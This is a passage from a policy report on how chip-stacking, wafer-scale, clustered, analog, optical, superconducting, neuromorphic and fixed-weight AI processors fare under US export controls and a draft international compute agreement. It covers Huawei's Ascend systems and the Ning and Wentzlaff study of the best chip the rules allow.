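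Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phones. An H100 at 700 watts gives off about 0.86 watts per square millimeter, perhaps ten times as much as a phone processor, and two such layers would have to shed twice that through one surface. He answered the objection in September with measurements from the Kirin, in a paper listed in ChinaXiv's *韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (2026), arguing that moving data uses more energy than computing does. That may be true, but phone measurements are weak evidence for a 700-watt accelerator. AMD already stacks its accelerators and puts mainly cache and input-output circuits, which run cooler, in the lower layer. Huawei expects to use LogicFolding in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, only around 2030, and TrendForce reports that the company plans packages with three or more active layers over the next decade.

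Stacking dies can increase transistor density without crossing a node limit. Two bonded 40 nm dies would have about as many transistors per square millimeter of package as one 28 nm die, but neither die would meet the draft agreement's definition of an advanced chip. A transistor count, however, includes both layers. Based on Huawei's own density figure, the Kirin 9050 Pro has about 28.7 billion transistors, so even a phone chip can now come close to the foundry rule's threshold of 30 billion. SMIC isn't subject to that rule, but a foreign foundry that made a similar chip would be.

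Performance density works against the rule's purpose here. A 400-square-millimeter data-center chip with a TPP of 2,300 has a performance density of 5.75, which puts it in the lower tier of the AI-chip entry. If the designer bonds it to a cache die of the same size, made cheaply on a 16 nm process, the counted area doubles and the density falls to 2.9. The chip is then outside the entry, although the extra cache makes it faster at generating text. BIS could reply that a die holding only cache is not a logic die and adds no area. That would be harder to argue for a die like the Kirin's lower one, which also holds input-output circuits.

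### The claim about 14 nm chips

In November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, made a far stronger claim for stacking. He told an industry summit that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could match Nvidia's 4 nm processors. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes* translates the speech. Wei said that such chips would use 85 percent less energy than "traditional architectures" and cost 57 percent as much. He named no chip, gave no test results and did not specify the architecture he was comparing them with. TrendForce (2025), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that he also promised a "fully home-grown supply chain."

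Tom's Hardware called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that it exists. No working chip seems to have become public since. However, Alibaba researchers used the technique in a small prototype for recommending products, presented in 2022, which bonded 55 nm logic to 25 nm DRAM.

Press reports of the speech also gave a computing rate, which is missing from the translation. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives it as 120 trillion operations per second. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, the chip would be about as fast as Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and an eighth as fast as an H100. Wei spoke of a computing center capable of 10²¹ operations per second, which would need 8.3 million such chips or about a million H100s.

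The claim is more plausible for memory bandwidth. With pads every 10 micrometers, an 800-square-millimeter stack has 8 million connections. If a tenth of them carried 1 gigabit per second each, the processor could read 100 terabytes per second, 30 times as much as an H100, provided the DRAM could supply data that fast. A 14 nm stack could therefore in principle beat a 4 nm chip at generating text for a single user, but Wei's comparison looks wrong for training.

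Capacity is another obstacle. An 800-square-millimeter layer holds 20 gigabytes at the density where the American limit on DRAM begins. The Alibaba prototype stored only 64 megabits per square millimeter, which would give 6.4 gigabytes on the same area. The 60-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would need at least three chips with one layer each, or one chip with several layers of memory, which would trap more heat.

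Both processes meet the US definition of an advanced node, although press reports call them mature, so American suppliers need a license to equip factories for either half of the stack. The finished chip would fall outside the AI-chip entry. At 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second its TPP would be 1,920, and on a die of more than 600 square millimeters its density would be below 3.2. That hardly matters for a chip that China would make and use at home. The draft agreement's node limit covers the design, and under its TPP limit an owner could keep 131 of the chips unregistered.

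### A processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras never cuts its wafer into separate chips. It extends the wiring across the narrow strips where a saw would normally cut, so signals can cross the wafer without going through a package. Its current processor, made at 5 nm, has about 57 times the area of an H100.

No foundry can make a wafer without defects, so the processor has to work around them. Cerebras divides the processor into some 970,000 cores and routes signals past the broken ones. The processor needs only 900,000 of them. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a wafer would have about 46 defects. Each disables a core of about 0.05 square millimeters, so the total loss is only about 2.3 square millimeters.

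The harder limits are cooling and connections to the outside. The system draws about 23 kilowatts. The wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory, less than one H100, and its network connection carries 1.2 terabits per second, a sixth of what an H100's links carry. In May 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis nevertheless measured these wafers running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 1,038 for a system of Nvidia Blackwell processors. Storing Maverick's 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take 19 wafers.

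Any rule that counts chips would count this processor as one. A transistor limit would easily catch it, since it has 4 trillion transistors. Its TPP is less certain, because the 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second that Cerebras advertises apparently includes operations on zeros, which the processor skips. The advertised rate gives a TPP of 2 million, so six wafers would fit within the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule. If the rate without skipping were a tenth as high, 60 would fit. A single wafer would exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents at the advertised rate but not at the lower one.

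Wafer-scale integration also works on old processes, where a node limit is weakest. In 2023, Chinese researchers described Big Chip, a 22 nm processor with 256 cores on 16 chiplets, which they planned to expand to 1,600 cores. A wafer filled with the 28 nm copy of the H100 from the earlier cluster calculation would have a TPP of about 74,000, nearly as much as five H100s. The American node definition would not cover it, because its transistors are planar, but the performance threshold of 4,800 would.

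### CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

Huawei's answer to Nvidia's faster processors is to link more of its own. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors. Huawei uses more than five times as many chips, each about a third as fast:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 Ascend 910C | 72 Blackwell |
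| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | About 500 kW | About 120 kW |
| Aggregate TPP | 4.8 million | 2.9 million |

The Huawei system does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's with 4.1 times the power, so each operation takes about 2.5 times the energy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a factor of 2.3. Part of the extra energy goes to the connections between chips. Nvidia's chips share one rack and communicate over short copper cables. Huawei's fill 12 racks, with another four for switches, and need 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical design for 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because of its cost, power use and unreliability.

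Patel and colleagues argue that the extra power matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that each 910C in a CloudMatrix generated 1,943 tokens per second when running DeepSeek's R1 model, slightly more than the figure of about 1,850 that DeepSeek had reported for each of its Nvidia H800s. Each operator reported its own figure, and the conditions differed.

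The early systems are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can supply. Patel and colleagues say most of the dies came from TSMC, and that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. By September 2026, Huawei counted more than 1,000 deployed 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full-sized, they would contain 384,000 chips, with the combined computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s.

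The next generation puts even more weight on the links. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the specifications from which the TPP here follows:

| Chip | Release | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Early 2025 | 12,480 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| 950DT | Due late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
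| 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| 960PR | Planned for mid-2027 | 32,000 | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |

The Ascend 950 ranks below the 910C by the American measure. Huawei compensated by increasing the link bandwidth to 2.5 times its previous level and enlarging the system. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) describes a full configuration of 8,192 processors in about 160 cabinets, covering nearly 1,000 square meters. The version Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 processors.

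Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but also that it can't make enough chips for Chinese customers. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) reports sales of more than 1,000 Atlas 950 systems. That figure is probably for the 910C systems, since 1,000 full-sized Atlas 950s would need 8 million processors. A cloud service based on the Ascend 950 chips was due to open in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960, whose system will put optical connections closer to the processors.

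Matching stronger chips by linking weaker ones gets harder if the gap per chip widens. A Blackwell processor is about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. Nvidia's next processor, the VR200, was due in the same quarter as Huawei's 950DT. The VR200 is rated at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for training, compared with 2 quadrillion for the 950DT. Matching one VR200 would take 17 or 18 of Huawei's chips, along with extra power and links.

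The rules differ most in how they treat systems like these. Neither a node limit nor a per-chip limit restricts how many chips someone connects. TPP also ignores link speed, so an Ascend 950 gets a lower rating than a 910C despite its faster links. A quantity limit counts the whole system. If the limit is 12 million TPP, two full CloudMatrix systems stay below it and three exceed it. A full Atlas 950, with 65.5 million, also exceeds it, but an Atlas 950 with 1,024 processors has 8.2 million and does not.

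The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows 20 unregistered 910Cs, and its later memory limit reduces that to ten. A system that draws half a megawatt and fills 16 racks is also much easier to find than ten chips in a closet. The American limit has a different weakness, because it relies on licenses for chips under US jurisdiction and Huawei ships its own chips without them. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US rules, but the agency has little power over a buyer who does no business with the United States.

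### Controls on packaging equipment

A government that wants to restrict stacking and chiplets can control the machines that join dies, the firms that operate those machines or the parts that go into a package. The United States has relied mostly on its list of approved packaging firms and its limits on high-bandwidth memory and the tools for making it. Patel and colleagues recommend extending this approach with tighter controls on memory, factory tools, servicing and chemicals.

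Machines for bonding dies are harder to separate from ordinary production, and how hard depends on the technique:

| Technique | Equipment | Who else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Dies side by side | Older lithography tools, solder bonders | Makers of phone, computer and network chips |
| Stacked memory | Bonders that use heat and pressure | Some makers of other advanced packages |
| Hybrid bonding, die to wafer | High-precision placement tools | Makers of processors with stacked cache |
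| Hybrid bonding, wafer to wafer | Wafer aligners and bonders | Makers of camera sensors and flash memory |
| Linked systems | Optical transceivers | Operators of data centers and telephone networks |

Die-to-wafer bonding is the best candidate for a control because few companies make the tools and because it lets a manufacturer test dies before joining them, which matters most for large and expensive processors. B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told TechSoda that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict these tools strictly. He said Huawei therefore chose wafer-to-wafer bonding, for which the Austrian company EV Group sells machines more freely. Yang cites no regulation, so his claim about existing restrictions needs checking against the control lists. The equal-sized dies in the Kirin fit his claim that Huawei chose wafer-to-wafer bonding.

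Restricting wafer-to-wafer bonding would affect a much larger industry. Sony has used it for camera sensors since 2016, and China's Yangtze Memory for flash storage since about 2018. A limit on bonding precision that covered AI chips would also cover camera sensors, because sensor makers already bond at pitches of a few micrometers or less, finer than the 6 to 9 micrometers in the American and Taiwanese processors. BIS could copy its approach to older lithography machines and require a license only for factories that bond advanced logic, but a camera factory could later use the same machine to bond advanced logic.

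There may also be little time for such a control. Yang says the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech, with money from a state investment fund, can supply bonders for a pitch of 1.5 micrometers. Knowledge is also spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction, which would give Huawei more dies to stack. In October 2026 Qualcomm agreed to license Huawei patents. Bloomberg reported that they include some behind LogicFolding, though neither company has named any of the patents.

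Packaging plants could be more useful to inspectors than to export officials. Nearly every current AI processor passes through one to be joined with its memory, and by then its dies, memory and destination are all on record in one place. An inspector there can count finished processors, which is impossible at a foundry that ships loose dies. But these inspections would miss processors without stacked memory, such as Groq's, unless inspectors also watched ordinary packaging lines.

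## Chips that do not depend on small digital transistors

A node limit uses transistor size as a stand-in for usefulness in AI. This works for chips that multiply numbers with digital transistors, but some chips multiply with electric currents, light or superconducting loops, and others have a single model built into their wiring. If one of these designs worked well at 40 nm or coarser, it would fall outside both the US node definition and the draft agreement's 28 nm limit. Most working examples so far are either very small or made on fine processes.

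### Arithmetic inside a memory array

An analog in-memory chip stores each of a model's weights as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current passes through it. The cells sit where rows and columns of wire cross, and the chip applies each input to a row as a voltage. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into a column add up:

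current in column *j* = Σᵢ (conductance of cell *i,j* × voltage on row *i*)

If two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and their cells in one column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the currents through the cells are 2 and 3 microamps. The column carries 5 microamps, which is the sum of the two products of voltage and conductance. An array with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns does about a million multiply-accumulates at once without moving the weights.

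The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert every input to a voltage and every column current back to a number. Exact conversion takes a lot of energy and chip area. The product of two 8-bit numbers takes 16 bits, and a sum of 1,024 such products takes 26, far more than a fast converter can resolve. Designers can split the numbers into single bits and use only 128 rows at a time, which brings each sum down to 8 bits. The chip then needs 64 conversions for every 128 products, instead of one for every 1,024. In a 2022 comparison of designs, one that came close to exact results used 107 times the energy and 46 times the area of the most efficient one.

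Most designers therefore accept approximate answers. Neural networks tolerate some error, but conductance also varies between cells and drifts over time. IBM Research, which stores weights in a material that is partly crystal and partly glass, names precision and the connection to digital circuits as the two main problems.

An analog array doesn't need small transistors. The American company Mythic makes its M1076 chip on a 40 nm process and stores the weights in flash memory. According to Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022), the chip performs up to 25 trillion operations per second and holds 80 million weights without external memory. It would take 79 of these chips to match one H100's rated 8-bit speed, but 375 to hold the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples.

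IBM's best results come from 14 nm chips. One, from 2023, has 64 arrays and performs 63 trillion operations per second, and 9.8 trillion per joule, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Its efficiency is 3.4 times the H100's rated 8-bit efficiency, but IBM demonstrated the chip on a small task, sorting small pictures into ten categories. Also in 2023, another IBM group ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights on five analog chips, while an outside computer handled some of the digital steps.

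Much larger claims usually refer to the array alone. In 2020, the Belgian research center imec and the foundry GlobalFoundries reported a peak of 2,900 trillion operations per joule, about a thousand times the H100's rating. Their array was made at 22 nm and used weights with only three values. In October 2025, news reports described an analog chip from Peking University as "1,000 times faster" than a GPU. The researchers had solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices, at a precision comparable to 32-bit arithmetic. The factor of 1,000 was a projection for larger matrices, and the task was processing radio signals, not running a neural network.

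Language models add another difficulty because their attention mechanism multiplies numbers that change with every token, while flash and similar memories wear out and are slow to rewrite. *CHIPSMORE* (2026) proposes keeping a model's frozen weights in analog arrays and putting LoRA parameters, small matrices that adapt the model to a task, in digital memory beside them. Training is even harder because it changes every weight thousands of times. Investors still see a future for analog inference. Mythic, which nearly closed in 2022 for lack of money, raised $125 million in December 2025.

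### Computing with light

An optical chip represents an input as the brightness of a beam and multiplies it by a weight by dimming the beam. A detector that collects many beams produces a current proportional to their total brightness. The light loses little energy on the way, but the chip still needs lasers, modulators, detectors and the same kinds of converters as an analog array. The channels that guide the light are hundreds of nanometers wide, so a 90 nm process can make them.

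The most complete demonstration is from the American company Lightmatter, which described a six-die optical processor in *Nature* in April 2025. It ran the language model BERT, an image classifier and a program that plays Atari games, all small by current standards. Lightmatter reported 65.5 trillion operations per second, in a format it treats as 16-bit, from about 80 watts, including the power used by the conversion and control electronics. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. The optical dies use a 90 nm process, but the control dies use a 12 nm one.

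Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip, from 2023, has a much higher headline efficiency of 74,800 trillion operations per joule. Light from a scene passes through a fixed optical mask, which does more than 99 percent of the operations, and an electronic part made at 180 nm does the rest. The mask's operations are counted as those a digital computer would need to imitate it. The mask can't be reprogrammed. In tests, ACCEL sorted photographs into three classes with 82 percent accuracy. Nothing in the result suggests that such a device could run a language model.

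By 2025, Lightmatter was concentrating on optical links between ordinary processors. The German company Q.ANT delivered an optical processor to a supercomputing center near Munich that summer, mainly for evaluation.

### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting logic replaces transistors with Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors that switch in a few picoseconds. One switching event takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, far less than in a transistor. The junctions work only near 4 kelvin, however, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes at least

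(300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 watts

Real refrigerators need several hundred. Existing processes make features from a few hundred nanometers to a micrometer wide, so the factory does not need advanced lithography.

One of the most advanced superconducting processors is MANA, which researchers at Yokohama National University presented in 2020. They estimated that its circuits would be about 80 times as energy-efficient as comparable 7 nm electronics, even after counting the energy used for cooling. But MANA works on 4-bit numbers and has about 20,000 junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Superconducting memory is bulky, so a machine for AI would have to bring in data from ordinary memory at a higher temperature. The estimate for MANA doesn't cover such a machine. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up founded to build superconducting AI processors, said in 2025 that it planned a first basic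 chip by the end of 2026.

### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip imitates nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends one of its own when the total passes a limit, so an idle neuron uses almost no energy. The chip stores its weights next to the neurons. Most neuromorphic chips are digital, and they are made with a wide range of processes. IBM's TrueNorth of 2014 used 28 nm, the European SpiNNaker2 uses a 22 nm planar process, and Intel's Loihi 2 uses Intel 4, which requires EUV machines.

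Intel's largest system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel announced in 2024 that the system could perform more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about five times the H100's rating. The test network received random noise as its input. Intel had removed nine tenths of the network's connections, and only about a tenth of its neurons were active at a time, so the system apparently skipped most of the operations counted in that figure.

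A 2025 experiment by Steven Abreu and colleagues is a better guide to neuromorphic chips, which remain research tools. They ran a language model on Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of a small GPU made for robots and cameras. The model had 370 million parameters and an unusual design that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication.

### One model, one chip

When a GPU runs a finished model, it spends much of its energy fetching weights that never change. A designer can instead build the weights into the circuit. Multiplying by a fixed number takes a simpler circuit than multiplying by an arbitrary one. For example, a circuit can compute 5*x* by shifting *x* left two binary places and adding *x* to the result. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that fixed weights shrink each multiply-accumulate circuit by a factor of 4.85. It proposes making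 such chips, each built for a single model, at 28 or 40 nm.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, worked out a design for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights have 4 bits. They first calculated that fixed multipliers alone would cover 176,000 square millimeters at 5 nm and need $6 billion worth of masks, because every die would be different. Their solution puts the weights in the wiring. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so each artificial neuron has 16 regions, and wires carry each input to the region for its weight. If the inputs 5, 1, 4 and 6 have weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3, the circuit computes

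2 × (5 + 4) + 3 × (1 + 6) = 39

with two multiplications instead of four. A real neuron in the model has 2,880 inputs and still needs only 16 multiplications. The whole model then fits on 16 dies totaling 13,232 square millimeters. The dies share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including all the EUV ones, and older DUV machines can print the layers that hold the weights.

The machine would cost an estimated $184 million for the first version and $44 million for each new set of weights. Its claimed speed is 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times that of an H100. Nobody has built it, and the figures come from a detailed circuit layout and simulations with conversations of 2,000 tokens. The figures include memory, control and links between chips, which matter because the array that holds the weights draws only 77 of each chip's 308 watts.

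The comparison with the H100 is much less careful. The claimed speed advantage implies that an H100 produces 45 tokens per second, although its memory could deliver the weights needed for each token about 1,200 times a second. DeepSeek reported about 1,850 tokens per second from each of its H800s while serving many users with a model that uses seven times as many weights per token. Using that figure, the 16-chip machine's speed advantage is still large, but it falls from 5,555 times to 135 times, or about 8 times per chip. A similar correction reduces the claimed energy advantage from 1,047 times to about 25 times, which is also still large.

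At least one company, the Canadian start-up Taalas, has made a chip of this kind. Its HC1, introduced in February 2026, has Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 built in. The chip has 53 billion transistors on an 815-square-millimeter die and is made on TSMC's 6 nm process. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, about 20 times what an H100's memory would allow with 4-bit weights. The company acknowledges that storing most weights in 3 bits reduces quality somewhat. At this density, a model the size of gpt-oss-120B would need about 15 chips.

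### What a rule would make of a fixed-weight chip

The design by Liu and colleagues is easy to classify by process because it uses 5 nm FinFETs, which both the US node definition and the draft agreement's 28 nm limit cover. At TSMC's transistor density, each die could hold well over 100 billion transistors, so a foundry would also have to presume the die is a controlled AI chip.

The design's TPP is much harder to determine. Its circuits multiply 4-bit inputs by 4-bit weights, but there are several ways to count the rate of multiply-accumulates. Gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, because it is divided into groups of weights called experts and activates just a few at a time. The chip has a separate circuit for every weight, whether or not the weight is active.

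| What counts toward the rate | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents, 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used for each token, at the claimed speed | 640 | 0.6 |
| All weights, at the claimed speed | 14,600 | 15 |
| All weights, with every circuit working on every clock tick | 14.6 million | 14,800 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 1,000 because the circuits can take in a new set of inputs every 4 nanoseconds, while the system delivers a new token only every 4 microseconds. BIS defines the rate as the theoretical maximum, which favors the last row. By that measure, one chip would exceed the 12 million TPP limit that the November 2026 rule sets for a whole data center. The chip could not run at that rate, because it would melt if all its circuits worked at once. An exporter would argue for the first row, which puts the chip below every threshold in the AI-chip entry. The exporter could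 also count only the multiplications that physically take place, which would lower the figure by another factor of about 180.

All of these numbers share a problem, which is that an H100-equivalent describes a machine that can both run any model and train one. The fixed-weight machine might replace 100 or more H100s for people who want to use gpt-oss-120B, but none for people who want to train a different model. Its circuits compute in one direction only, so they can't even calculate the corrections training would make to their own weights.

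The machine could still help train other models by writing text for them to learn from. At the claimed speed, it would produce a trillion tokens in 46 days, as many as Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-1. It is therefore much less dangerous to an agreement that limits training than its output suggests, but it isn't harmless. Both the output and the model inside matter to a government that wants to limit the use of AI by a rival's armed forces or companies. Exporting such a chip also exports the model's weights. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule removed the separate US control on model weights, so the chip's classification now matters more.

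### Analog, optical and other chips under US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) worded the AI-chip entry to cover integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units." Read literally, this excludes purely analog or optical chips, however fast. But the notes list "in-memory processors" and "neural processors" as examples, and the TPP formula adds up all processing units on the chip without specifying "digital." Since almost every practical design includes a small digital controller, an official could argue that the entry also covers the whole analog array beside it.

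A multiply-accumulate is clearly defined in an analog array, where each cell performs one, but bit length is less clear. The input converter has a definite number of bits, but the cells and the output may resolve fewer, so the TPP formula can overstate the chip's precision. ACCEL has no bit length to put in the formula, because it computes by passing light through a mask. If each operation were counted as 1 bit, ACCEL would have a TPP of 4,600, just below the main threshold. At 8 bits, it would have 36,800, slightly more than Nvidia's B200.

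It is unclear how to count the operations that Hala Point skips. BIS uses the rate for dense matrices, so an official would presumably ignore the connections that Intel removed. But a chip that works only with pulses may never perform the dense matrix operations that this rate measures.

| Example | Process | US node definition | 28 nm limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 | 40 nm | Outside | Outside | 0.01 |
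| IBM's 64-array chip | 14 nm | Covered | Covered | 0.03 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 90 nm optics, 12 nm control | Control dies covered | Control dies covered | 0.07 |
| ACCEL | 180 nm electronics | Outside | Outside | 0.3 at 1 bit, 2.3 at 8 bits |
| MANA | Superconducting | Outside | Outside | Close to zero |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | Covered | Covered | No agreed rate |

Some of these machines fall under older entries in the US list, which define them by how they work. One entry covers "optical computers" and "neural computers," whatever their speed. A neural computer is one whose hardware can change the weights and number of its connections in response to earlier data. This seems to include Loihi 2, which can learn on the chip, but not chips with fixed weights. An optical computer must have logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices," which probably excludes Lightmatter's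 processor because electronics handle the signals between optical steps. Another entry covers superconducting logic if a gate's delay multiplied by its power is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. For a Josephson junction, that product is about 50,000 times smaller than the limit.

These older entries can require a license for a laboratory device that is useless for large models, but they do not bring the device under the November 2026 data-center limit. According to the National Law Review's list of covered items, optical and neural computers count toward that limit only if they also meet the thresholds for AI chips or for computers that contain them, so whether they count again depends on TPP.

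The draft agreement has no separate entries of this kind. Its 28 nm limit has no agreed meaning for optical dies and Josephson junctions, because node names refer to generations of transistors. The parties could agree to treat such devices as equivalent to some node, but they could not determine which one from how the devices are made.

### The case that these chips will stay marginal

The record so far favors the sceptics. Proponents of analog and optical computing have promised large efficiency gains for decades, but the gains have shrunk each time someone added the converters, memory and control circuits. Digital chips also keep improving. IBM's 14 nm analog chip had 3.4 times the rated efficiency of Nvidia's H100, but only about twice that of the B200, which Nvidia announced the following year. A company that needs five years to bring a new kind of computer to market has to beat the digital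 chips available by then and persuade programmers to rewrite software that already works on Nvidia's chips.

These technologies also do not reliably free a designer from fine processes. The strongest examples use 14, 12, 6 or 5 nm processes, or Intel 4, because finer digital circuits make the converters and controllers smaller and more efficient too. The exceptions at 40 nm and above handle small tasks. Nobody has shown that any of these technologies can train a large language model.

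Fixed-weight chips avoid most of these objections because they are ordinary digital circuits. But developers replace their leading models every few months, and even a new set of weights for the gpt-oss design would cost $44 million, so the chips make commercial sense only for a model that an operator expects to run heavily for a year or more.

### Does restriction speed them up?

A new technology must beat the H100 to attract companies that can buy H100s, but companies that can't will choose it if it beats the chips they can get. Restricting access to H100s can therefore make an inferior technology worth developing, and the experience gained may improve it.

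Chinese research offers some support for this. A week after the October 2023 rule, *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) predicted that China would invest heavily in neuromorphic, in-memory or other analog computing. It added that none of these approaches then showed promise for transformers, though new kinds of model might change that. ACCEL and the Peking University chip followed, as did Zhejiang University's Wukong, a neuromorphic computer with 960 chips and 2 billion artificial neurons, in August 2025.

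But the timing does little to show that export controls prompted this work. The ACCEL paper appeared the same month as the prediction, so the work must have begun years earlier. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown's CSET, counted research articles on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023 and found Chinese authors on 34 percent and American authors on 15 percent. Most of those years came before the 2022 controls. Americans and Europeans, who face no such controls, have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into optical and analog computing, mainly to save electricity. The forecast in *Wafer Wars* deserves some caution because Patel and colleagues also wrote that Nvidia could not design another chip for China under the new limits, and the H20 appeared within weeks.

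Chinese groups that have produced results with large models have mostly used digital hardware. In September 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, two language models partly inspired by neuromorphic ideas, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Its researchers trained them on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Huawei has responded to the controls mainly with a line of conventional processors. The fixed-weight design for gpt-oss comes from a Beijing institute and has a co-author at Cambricon, a Chinese chip company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2022. Even this design assumes a 5 nm process with EUV, which a restricted Chinese company cannot order from TSMC and SMIC cannot supply.

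That design could nevertheless become the most serious challenge to a node limit if someone adapted it to an older process. At the transistor densities used in the earlier cluster calculation, a 28 nm version would need about 120 dies instead of 16 and draw 35 to 83 kilowatts instead of 7. A 40 nm version, which would fall outside the draft agreement's definition, would need roughly 240 dies and still more power. Serving the same users with H100s would take up to 170 kilowatts. These figures are rough because nobody has published a layout, the older circuits would be slower, and 240 dies would have to exchange far more data. But a factory with no advanced lithography machines could make the dies, and a state that expected to use one good model for several years could afford them.

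## Writing rules that still hold when designs change

A limit on one feature of a chip gives its designer a reason to improve the others. Nvidia's products for China show what one company chose to sell under each US rule, but not the best chip it could have sold. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) used simulation to look for that chip.

### The best chip the rules allow

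August Ning and David Wentzlaff, computer architects at Princeton University, started from the three quantities that US rules had limited: TPP, performance density and, in the 2022 version, the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Within these limits, a designer can change memory bandwidth, the size and speed of the on-chip memories, and how the arithmetic circuits are divided into cores. Ning and Wentzlaff searched the compliant designs and estimated how fast each would run a language model, with separate estimates for processing a prompt and generating an answer.

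The optimized designs processed prompts 4 percent faster and generated text 27 percent faster than a chip that the rules restrict. The gain was smaller for prompts because processing them depends on arithmetic speed, which the TPP threshold caps. A designer can speed up that work only by keeping the arithmetic circuits busier. Generation speed depends mostly on memory speed, which the 2022 and 2023 thresholds did not limit. If reading memory takes 80 percent of generation time, memory that is 36 percent faster makes generation 27 percent faster.

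The result doesn't mean that a compliant chip can replace every restricted one. A 4 percent gain in prompt processing implies that the baseline chip had about as much arithmetic capacity as the rules allow, such as Nvidia's A100, whose TPP of 4,992 is just over the main limit. The H100 has 3.3 times the permitted TPP, and no choice of caches would make up that difference on a long prompt.

Even a good simulator of language-model inference is off by about 4 percent on average. The error partly cancels when the same simulator is used for both designs, but the gain in prompt processing is too small to rely on, while the gain in generation is much larger than the error. A simulation also can't show whether a foundry could make the chip at a reasonable yield, whether the maker could buy enough fast memory, or whether customers would rewrite their software for it. Inference results are little guide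 to training on thousands of linked chips. A search can find only designs that its parameters can describe, so a search that varies caches and cores won't find a chip with a model built into its wiring.

### Limits on a chip's architecture

*Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning's 2025 thesis, remarks that current regulations seem counterintuitive to chip designers, who usually start with a program and ask which part of the chip limits its performance. Because the rules start with a peak arithmetic rate that few programs reach, Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding limits on the parts of a chip that AI work depends on.

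Three real chips show what such a limit could do. The last column gives the most text each could generate for a single user of the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, stored at 8 bits per parameter:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 1,912 | 864 GB/s | 29 |
| V100 | 2,000 | 900 GB/s | 30 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 133 |

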